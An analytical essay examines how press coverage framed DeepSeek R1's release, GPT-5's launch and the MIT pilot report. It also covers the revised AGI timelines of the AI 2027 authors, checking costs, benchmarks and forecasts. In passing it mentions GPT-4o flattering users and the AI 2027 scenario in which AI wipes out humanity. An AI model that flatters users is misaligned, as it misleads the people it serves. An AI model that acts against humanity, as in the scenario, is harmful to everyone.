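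On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to work through problems step by step. It performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and anyone could download it. The next day the specialist newsletter Interconnects covered it as a replication of o1 in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. DeepSeek's free app, which showed users the model's reasoning, went viral.

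A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%, from $142.62 to $118.51, and the Nasdaq index lost more than 3% (Athrappully, 2025). Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, which depend on Nvidia's chips for their data centre business, each fell by at least 8.7%, according to NBC DFW. Fortune ran an AFP story under the headline *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), and McKenna (2025) wrote of a "brutal rout" in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. Both stories appeared after trading had opened and described a fall already under way, so they cannot have started it.

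Earlier coverage may have moved share prices. Investors could have read the cost figure in December, which suggests that growing attention affected prices more than new information about costs did. But R1 and the app's popularity were new, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the coverage. DeepSeek's release of an improved R1 in May 2025 drew no comparable reaction. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, the blogger thezvi argues that the first R1 benefited from its visible reasoning and from arriving just before a series of rival releases. Investors had also heard of DeepSeek by May, so a smaller reaction was likely anyway.

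The fall in Nvidia's share price is poor evidence about AI timelines. It shows that investors expected lower profits from selling chips. An investor who thought AI had suddenly become cheaper to build could have sold Nvidia shares while expecting transformative AI sooner. Bond yields may be a better guide to investors' expectations for the whole economy. Nvidia's shares recovered within months, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion.

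### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers only V3's final training run. The additional training for R1 cost $294,000, which DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates what DeepSeek spent on its servers. DeepSeek shares these servers with the investment fund High-Flyer and also uses them for research and running finished models.

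| Item | Cost | In the $5.576 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training of V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | $5.328 million | Yes |
| Training V3 to handle longer texts | $0.238 million | Yes |
| Final adjustments to V3 | $0.01 million | Yes |
| Turning V3 into R1 | $0.294 million | No |
| Earlier research and trial runs | Not disclosed | No |
| Servers (SemiAnalysis' estimate) | About $1.6 billion | No |
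| Operating the servers (SemiAnalysis' estimate) | $944 million | No |

Outside checks support DeepSeek's reported cost for the run itself, which some people suspected was understated. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates the computation from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter used per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴, operations. At the reported hours, the chips would have been working at only 23% of their capacity, so if anything the run was expensive. The standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million.

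The comparisons with American companies were the weaker part of the story. Sam Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* points out that he did not say whether that meant one run or included failed runs and experiments. Bank of America called DeepSeek's claim "misleading" because it left out research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That seems unfair to DeepSeek, whose report mentions the exclusion straight after giving the total, though other people dropped it when they repeated the number.

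### Was V3 cheaper than the trend predicted?

AI models had been getting cheaper for years, so a low cost is only surprising if it beats the trend. The best test uses an estimate that DeepSeek could not have influenced. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If an earlier model cost C, a model of equal quality *m* months later should therefore cost

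C × 2^(−m/8).

The answer depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The table uses $100 million for GPT-4. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it uses $30 million and a gap of 8 months, because Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, put the cost at "a few $10M's" and the gap between the two training runs at 7 to 10 months. Meta published the number of chip hours for Llama 3.1 405B, so that comparison doesn't require a guess about cost.

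| Earlier model | Cost | Months before V3 | Predicted for V3 | Range, from 5- to 14-month halving | Reported for V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $100 million | 21 | $16 million | $5–35 million | $5.6 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $30 million | 8 | $15 million | $10–20 million | $5.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million chip hours | 5 | 20 million hours | 15–24 million hours | 2.8 million hours |

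V3 beat the central prediction every time, by a factor of about three for the first two models and seven for Llama. These gaps are weaker evidence of a break than they appear. The ranges express uncertainty about the *average* rate of improvement, and individual models vary around that average. Llama also needed a lot of compute for its level of performance, since it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Falling chip prices also lower costs in dollars, but Ho and colleagues' estimate doesn't include them. However, V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the first row understates its advantage.

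Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued that V3 was on trend at best. He guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, which he thought accounted for another factor of two in cost. He therefore considered a model about eight times cheaper "totally normal". An eightfold drop from $30 million would be $3.75 million, less than DeepSeek spent.

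That calculation allows nearly a full year of progress. With Amodei's gap of 7 to 10 months, the same assumptions imply a cost of $4.7 million to $6.7 million, and DeepSeek's figure falls in the middle. Without the allowance for the model's lower quality, they imply $9 million to $13 million. So the claim that DeepSeek's cost was on trend depends heavily on Amodei's judgment that a rival's model was worse than his own company's.

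Later estimates of the trend don't settle the matter, partly because they vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses falling prices to estimate a rate of about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a higher rate. At tenfold a year, V3 was almost exactly on trend even if it was as good as Sonnet. But these estimates draw on evidence from DeepSeek's generation of models, so using them to test whether DeepSeek broke the trend is partly circular.

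V3 was probably somewhat cheaper to train than the trend known in 2024 implied, but by much less than a comparison of $6 million with billions suggested. One model can't show a structural change, because that would require costs to keep falling faster. American companies may also have reached similar efficiency without publishing it. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek's software was still about six months behind that of the American companies.

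### What was new anyway

A model can follow the expected trend and still be newsworthy. Amodei conceded that no Chinese company had previously been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs, and he considered this geopolitically significant. R1 was also free to download, and had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025, according to Scientific American.

The most important news for researchers may have been how simple the recipe was. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without examples of human reasoning. For each problem, the model produced 16 answers, and a program rewarded answers that were correct and in the right format. Each answer then got a score:

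(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, those 4 score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, which raised R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that Amodei's essay passed over R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered more significant than R1. Later events support the objection somewhat. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Amodei would reply that the method was new and still cheap to scale up, so several companies could copy o1 for a short time, until the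 leaders spent much more.

These facts gave forecasters little reason to change their estimates of when the *first* company would build a very capable system, since OpenAI already had o1. There was a much better reason to revise forecasts of how many companies or countries would soon have one. Amodei still thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, because he had already assumed that costs would fall.

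### Opposite lessons about export controls

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip with a slower network connection that Nvidia could legally sell there until October 2023.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a paper from May 2025, took V3 as evidence that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models near the frontier. Amodei concluded that the controls mattered more than ever. He argued that they were never meant to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips. In his view, the most capable future systems would need millions, and smugglers who can hide $1 billion of trade would struggle to hide $100 billion. Both conclusions could be true. The main question is whether clever engineering can keep substituting for chips as the leaders spend more. DeepSeek's chief executive had complained that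 the company's problem was chip bans, not money, which suggests that the controls did hurt.

Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1, so the release gave him a new argument for a view he already held. It is hard to find a decision maker who demonstrably changed their mind because of the release.

Governments and companies acted less consistently than the recommendations would suggest. Amodei wanted to ban the H20, a weaker chip still on sale to China. The US government restricted it in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer. In its AI Action Plan, the government also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test Chinese models, and CAISI's tests included DeepSeek's. In late 2026, nearly two years after R1, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under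 threat as models may fall behind* links this to a scandal involving Nvidia. Meanwhile, American companies kept buying chips.

### Chip demand and the US lead in late 2026

Investors who sold on 27 January feared that spending on AI chips had peaked. Analysts at Cantor predicted that it would rise and recommended buying Nvidia, according to Gizchina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek's Rise*. Amodei likewise expected companies to spend any savings on training better models.

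The optimists were right about demand. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024 and $57.0 billion a year later (NVIDIA, 2025). By October 2026 it was $115.8 billion, more than triple the figure two years earlier, and data centres supplied $107.6 billion of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). This doesn't prove that cheaper training caused the growth, because demand might have grown as much without DeepSeek.

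The US lead is harder to judge. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. That July the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Yet Stanford's AI Index had declared the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

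Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of test and units. Bloomberg's 3% compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark. Scores this close to the maximum can't differ by much, but the Chinese model still missed about 14% more points than the American one. On a broader index in November 2026, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware. CAISI also uses private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the agency probably has a political agenda.

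On most of these measures, American AI companies kept their lead despite the "crisis". But Amodei's expectation that few companies would be able to keep producing good reasoning models also appears to have been wrong. Several Chinese developers still produce them, usually less than a year behind the American companies.

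## GPT-5 in August 2025: a release reported as a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Over the next few weeks, *New Scientist*, the *New Yorker* and the *Financial Times* all published articles suggesting that AI progress might be slowing or stopping. In a post titled *GPT-5*, the blogger thezvi called this a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment", arguing that people underrated GPT-5 because of many of the same forces that had led them in January to overrate DeepSeek's model, which was only somewhat cheaper than the trend implied.

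GPT-5 was a small improvement on models released a few months earlier and a large improvement on GPT-4. Whether it showed a slowdown therefore depends on which earlier model it is compared with, and most articles did not specify this.

### A large promise and a bad launch

Sam Altman had said he was "scared" by GPT-5 and introduced it as a "PhD-level expert" in everyone's pocket, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025). The name raised expectations further, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 had both astonished people. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford mentions a rumour that OpenAI had considered using the name for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 but found each too weak.

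The launch went badly. OpenAI withdrew its older models from ChatGPT without warning and introduced a "router", software that chose between a quick version of GPT-5 and slower ones that reason before answering. The router malfunctioned on the first day. At least two charts in OpenAI's presentation had bars that did not match their numbers. Thousands of users signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o, an earlier model, and within a week Altman restored it for paying subscribers.

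The router also made GPT-5 hard to judge, because two reviewers could disagree about it after using different models. Willison (2025) quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that a user asking "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. On one index, GPT-5 ranked first at its highest setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

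Some of the anger had little to do with GPT-5's abilities. According to thezvi, many users missed GPT-4o's habit of flattering them. But the episode was easy to read as a technical failure. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, took GPT-4o's return as a sign of the industry's difficulties and described the model as more than two years old, when it was actually 15 months old.

### "Is AI hitting a wall?"

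*New Scientist* ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". The *New Yorker* asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects these headlines and argues that a false story was becoming the consensus.

The *Financial Times* article contains an unusually clear example of framing by selection. It quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on AI's applications than on abstract ideas like AGI. It omitted the sentence in which he went on to say that the technology was still advancing very rapidly and that today's systems were very limited compared with what was coming. The newspaper restored the sentence after Brundage complained in public, but Obsolete found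 no correction notice, and thezvi thinks most readers had seen the shorter version by then.

Journalists did not invent the idea of a slowdown. On launch day François Fleuret, an AI researcher at Meta, wrote that "we are seeing the plateau". A writer at the newsletter Transformer called GPT-5 a "surprisingly incremental release", then decided within a day that this had been too hasty and published *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

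In the Bloomberg article, the career coach Said Kaymakci gives a rare first-person account of a changed belief. Kaymakci had believed Altman's claim that AGI was near but stopped believing it in August. Kaymakci attributes the change to the product's performance and the loss of features, and does not mention news coverage. Kaymakci also concluded that AI needs much stricter regulation, so not everyone disappointed by GPT-5 became less worried about AI.

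### The MIT report on failed pilots

On 18 August a second story reinforced the first. Estrada (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that only about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots produced rapid revenue growth, according to a report from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. Other outlets shortened this to "95% of AI pilots fail". Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies tied to AI fell that week.

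In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025) thinks investors were looking for a reason to sell. Altman had also just said there was a bubble in privately held AI start-ups, so it is unknown how much of the selling the report caused. Its finding was not very new. In 2023 the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and the stock market did not react.

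The headline figure was also probably wrong. According to the report, 60% of organisations had investigated custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the other 95% includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among the organisations that did run one, the success rate was 25%.

Wiblin's calculation assumes that all three percentages are shares of the same total. The report never explains whether they are, as Raynovich (2025) complains in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*. If the 5% were a share of the organisations that ran pilots, the headline would be right, though only for custom tools. But the report also says that about 67% of projects with outside suppliers and 33% of in-house projects reached deployment. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate, unless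 the report defines success differently in each place.

The report counted a tool as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so one that broke even counted as a failure. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor whom Raynovich quotes, read the report several times and could not find where the 95% came from. He called on the project to publish its data or retract the report.

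The sample was also small. Estrada reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and Kahn repeated those numbers, but the report lists 52 interviews and a survey of 153 leaders. If the 5% comes from the interviews, as Wiblin suspects, it represents two or three organisations. For three out of 52, a 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 16%.

Few reporters could have checked any of this at first, because readers had to request the report through an online form. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report recommends agents that remember and learn, and it names NANDA's own technology. Kahn saw no sign that NANDA's interest in agents had skewed the results.

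The pilots may have been going badly despite the report's flaws. But even a sound report would have been weak evidence about the pace of AI progress, because it measured adoption rather than capability. The pilots used models older than GPT-5, and according to Kahn, the report attributed failure mainly to people and organisations not knowing how to use the tools. Staff at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used general chatbots for work, which few headlines mentioned.

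### Modest compared with what?

Many reviewers compared GPT-5 with its rivals. It scored below Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Wildeford adds that it scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on an independent run of a software test, and roughly level with Google's and xAI's models on PhD-level science questions. These results show that OpenAI had no large lead, but they do not measure how fast the field was moving. If several companies are improving quickly, a new model from any of them will look only slightly better than the rest.

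Measuring the pace of progress requires a comparison over time. The *New Scientist* article said that on many benchmarks, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Asked by Obsolete for examples, the article's author, Alex Wilkins, named MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a test of coding. The table lists both alongside harder tests and METR's time horizons at a 50% success rate.

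| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | – | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| Difficult mathematics problems | – | 9.3% (GPT-4o) | Nearly 97% (GPT-5 Pro) |
| Time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

MMLU and HumanEval had become *saturated*, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show much further improvement. GPT-4 had gained 42 points on MMLU and left only 14 for all later models to gain, so even a perfect score by GPT-5 would have looked like a "slowdown".

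Counting errors instead of correct answers partly removes this ceiling. On HumanEval, GPT-4 cut the error rate from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, and GPT-5 cut it to 6.6%, a factor of five, so GPT-5 was the bigger step by this measure. On MMLU, GPT-4 cut the error rate from 56% to 14%, a factor of four. OpenAI's o3, released before GPT-5, had already halved that to 7%, according to Epoch AI. The second step on MMLU was smaller whether measured by errors or by correct answers, although a few faulty questions could make a perfect score unattainable.

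The harder tests are biased in the opposite direction. Researchers build new benchmarks from problems that current models fail, so GPT-4's low scores partly reflect how they chose the questions. Epoch AI deliberately compared each model on tests that its predecessor had struggled with, and found dramatic gains both times. It acknowledges that this choice is subjective.

METR's time horizons have no maximum score and cover all three models. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 the horizon grew from 9 seconds to 5 minutes, a factor of 33. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 it grew from 5 minutes to 137 minutes, a factor of 27. (Epoch AI gives 36 and 25.) Obsolete concedes that this suggests a relative slowdown, but notes that the second gap was five months shorter. Allowing for that reverses the result. If a horizon grows by a factor *r* in *m* months, it doubles every

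m / log₂ r

months. The first gap lasted 34 months, so the horizon doubled every 34/5.06, or 6.7, months. The second lasted 29 months, which gives 29/4.78, or 6.1. Epoch AI's factors also make the second period slightly faster.

The difference is too small to prove an acceleration. METR's range for GPT-5 ran from 1 hour to 4.5 hours, so the true factor could have been anywhere from 12 to 54, and the doubling time anywhere from about 8 months to 5 months. The data fit a steady pace or a modest change either way, but they do not support a halt.

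Steady progress can look like a slowdown when it is split into more releases. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. If the five steps had been equal, each would have multiplied the time horizon by 1.9, and a journalist comparing GPT-5 with o3 would have seen only the last of them. Wagenaar and Timmers' students made a similar mistake when they predicted less growth after seeing the same series in smaller steps. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with large gains on hard tests. If it had named that model GPT-5, journalists might have reported a breakthrough, even though the models would have been the same.

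### The case for a slowdown

A few weeks before the release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted which problems GPT-5 would leave unsolved. On launch day, he wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that all of them seemed to remain. He granted "good progress on many fronts" but saw no giant leap, and criticised OpenAI for leaving ARC-AGI-2 out of its presentation. His predictions deserve more credit than an explanation made afterwards would, though a few hours with the model was little time to check them.

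In the *New Yorker* article, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport suggests why progress might be fading. He attributes the leaps made by GPT-3 and GPT-4 to *pretraining*, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Companies made the models and the body of text much larger each time. After GPT-4, he argues, further increases brought diminishing returns, so companies turned to *post-training*, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it. Post-training can raise scores on specific tests without producing another general leap.

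GPT-5 was not a test of the first half of this argument. Rohan Pandey, who worked on it at OpenAI, said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the model before, and that GPT-5 did not. We therefore cannot infer from its modest gains what another hundredfold increase would have done.

But OpenAI's decision not to attempt one is itself evidence. Wildeford inferred from GPT-5's speed that OpenAI had built it on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, perhaps because the larger one was not worth its cost. Altman instead said that OpenAI was short of chips and could not have served a giant model to everyone who wanted it. GPT-5 would be cheap and fast under either explanation, so its release does not show which is right.

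The sceptics had a stronger case about usefulness. Marcus told Newport that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, despite higher benchmark scores. Obsolete, which rejects the slowdown story, cites two METR studies that support this. In one, AI tools may have slowed programmers down while making them feel faster. In the other, AI-written code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it. Wildeford also reports that a mathematician and a leading election forecaster noticed little improvement in their own fields.

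Wildeford also explains why benchmarks might overstate how capable the models are. Benchmarks work best on tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards correct answers, works best on the same tasks, so companies improve their models most on the kinds of tasks that researchers test most.

The measured rate of progress can be right even if the scores are inflated. If real work were so much messier than METR's tasks that every true time horizon was a tenth of the measured one, GPT-4's would be 30 seconds and GPT-5's just under 14 minutes, still a 27-fold increase. The measured rate is too high only if the gap between tests and real work was widening. Greater use of reinforcement learning since 2024 is a good reason to suspect that it was, but the evidence in August 2025 did not show by how much.

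### A forecaster who cut the odds

After GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered his forecast for AI that could fully automate AI research and development. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives the chance of such AI by the start of 2029 and by the start of 2033. The other rows of the table follow from these two figures.

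| When AI fully automates AI research | Forecast at the start of 2025 | Forecast after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

Greenblatt lowered the probability for the years before 2029 from 25% to 15% and moved half of those ten points to the next four years. The drop changes the odds from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, which is how far a Bayesian would move on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.53.

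Greenblatt reasoned from trend data. In early 2025, Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought time horizons to eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Automation before 2029 would probably require AI that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The length of tasks AI could do would have to double every 96 days to reach that point, and Greenblatt expected it to double about every 170 days.

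The post says that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than its historical rate, which contradicts the headlines about a slowdown. Greenblatt's forecast still fell, as those headlines would suggest, but it fell because a hoped-for acceleration had not appeared. Greenblatt counted the steady trend as evidence for automation by 2033, since it made an early plateau less likely, but judged that the other evidence outweighed it.

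Others interpreted the same measurement differently because they had expected different results. Wildeford had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and kept a median forecast of 2033 for AGI. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called GPT-5 somewhat above trend. Greenblatt and Wildeford disagree less than it appears, because Wildeford also thought GPT-5 had ruled out a very rapid take-off through reinforcement learning, and a forecaster can make the earliest dates less likely without moving the median.

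GPT-5's results disappointed both journalists, who wrote about a slowdown, and Greenblatt, who lowered a probability. This common cause could make headlines and forecasts move together in August 2025 even if Greenblatt had read no news that month. Someone who plotted one against the other might still conclude that the headlines had changed Greenblatt's forecast.

Greenblatt's published reasoning makes the direct route more plausible, although people do not always know what has influenced them. Researchers could learn more from news that contained no information about capability, such as the MIT report. If forecasts of AI's *abilities* dropped in the days after 18 August, GPT-5's test results probably weren't the reason, because forecasters had known them for more than a week. No known study has checked for such a drop.

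### What Washington concluded

The slowdown story reached Washington quickly. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that people there who barely used AI were asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure", a premise he did not share. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would see preparations for transformative AI as less urgent.

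On 9 August, two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The full post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), does not name GPT-5. Sacks argued that the leading models perform about equally well and keep overtaking one another, which should not happen if one system were improving itself and leaving the rest behind. He called predictions of mass job loss as overhyped as AGI itself, but also saw "strong improvement" and warned that the situation could change.

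Close competition is good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead. It is much weaker evidence about how soon transformative AI will arrive, because five companies can advance toward it at the same pace. The scenarios Sacks had in mind also depend on AI that can do most AI research, and in August 2025 no company was known to have such AI. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, went further and described the notion of imminent AGI as "now effectively proven wrong", but one product release could not prove it wrong.

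President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China came before GPT-5's release, so the reaction to the launch did not prompt it. Obsolete writes that the decision came shortly after Sacks's post, but Nvidia announced on 14 July, more than three weeks before the launch, that the government had promised to grant the licences. Fortune (2025) reported the announcement the next day, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) was already calling it a dramatic reversal. A backlog of applications was still holding up shipments in early August, so officials may have carried out parts of the decision after the launch.

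The *Financial Times* made a broader version of the claim, quoting a think-tank researcher who linked the government's efforts to spread American AI abroad to a weaker belief in a sudden take-off. thezvi replied that the administration had put market share first for months, and that Sacks had been making the same argument since taking the job. GPT-5 gave these officials a new talking point. Kasten's account suggests that it may also have changed the minds of people who followed AI less closely, but nobody has traced a decision to those people.

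### Progress after August 2025

Newport had asked whether the AI of August 2025 was about as good as it would get for a while, but models kept improving. Marcus had accused OpenAI of leaving out the ARC-AGI-2 test. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it in November 2026. The same month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period that included GPT-5's release.

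The complaint about usefulness has also weakened. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing. Revenue can grow because more customers buy the same product, but companies are unlikely to spend twelve times as much on tools they do not find more useful.

Newport may still have been right that returns to pretraining had diminished. We can't tell from higher scores which kind of training produced them, and AI could have kept improving quickly because post-training turned out to be more powerful than the comparison to tuning a car suggested. In that case, the error would be inferring from diminishing returns to pretraining that AI progress as a whole was slowing.

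Greenblatt's forecast cannot be scored until 2029. If the faster pace lasts, the August revision will have gone in the wrong direction, although it was reasonable given the measurements available that month.

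## AI 2027 and the press reports of its authors' revised dates

In 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, like Greenblatt, moved his forecast to later dates. In January 2026, newspapers in several countries reported that he had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. Some of the reports made the change look much bigger than it was, mainly because reporters misunderstood what Kokotajlo and his co-authors had meant by "2027".

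### A story set in the most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might develop. It predicts that within a decade, superhuman AI will affect the world more than the industrial revolution did. In its story, AI takes over coding in 2027 and speeds up AI research so much that *superintelligence*, AI far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task, arrives later that year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity around 2030 and one that is more hopeful.

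The authors called the scenario their best guess but also one of many possible futures. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explains that they chose what seemed most likely on the big questions, such as timing, and then had to invent details they knew were individually improbable. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would end up with the goals described in the story.

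When work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The launch announcement on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, was titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The post explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying.

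### Mode and median

A forecast's *mode* is its most likely year, and its *median* is the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. The two are the same in a bell curve, but forecasts of transformative AI are usually lopsided, since it cannot arrive in the past and could take many decades. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, adds that computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years. If transformative AI does not arrive while both are growing fast, it could take much longer.

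Here is an invented forecast of this kind, made at the end of 2025.

| Year AI arrives | Probability | Probability that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 9% | 41% |
| 2030 | 7% | 48% |
| 2031 | 6% | 54% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% | 70% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | – |

The forecaster's mode is 2027 and their median is 2031. They can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for transformative AI to arrive while being 80% sure that it will not have arrived by the end of that year.

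If a forecaster's mode is 2027 and median is 2031, a reporter who hears the mode one year and the median the next will report a four-year delay, even if the forecast has not changed. If the forecaster does move every probability one year later, the mode becomes 2028 and the median 2032, and the same reporter will report a five-year delay, although both figures have moved by one year.

### How far the authors moved

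AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives its authors' past median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI that could automate all white-collar work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

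The project treats a bare year as the middle of that year, so in nine months Kokotajlo's date moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Both gave reasons at the time. In August, Kokotajlo had talked to Greenblatt and broadly agreed with his argument for later dates. Lifland's July revision followed corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also estimated, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, that events were moving at roughly 65% of the story's pace on measurable predictions. Neither cited press coverage as a reason, although they would not necessarily have mentioned it in such brief notes.

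AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on 31 December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. But the authors' own forecasts hardly moved when it came out. Lifland had already revised his in November based on the model's intermediate results, and Kokotajlo's median moved by only about half a year between November and January. The delay that newspapers reported in January had mostly happened months earlier.

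### "Officially postponed"

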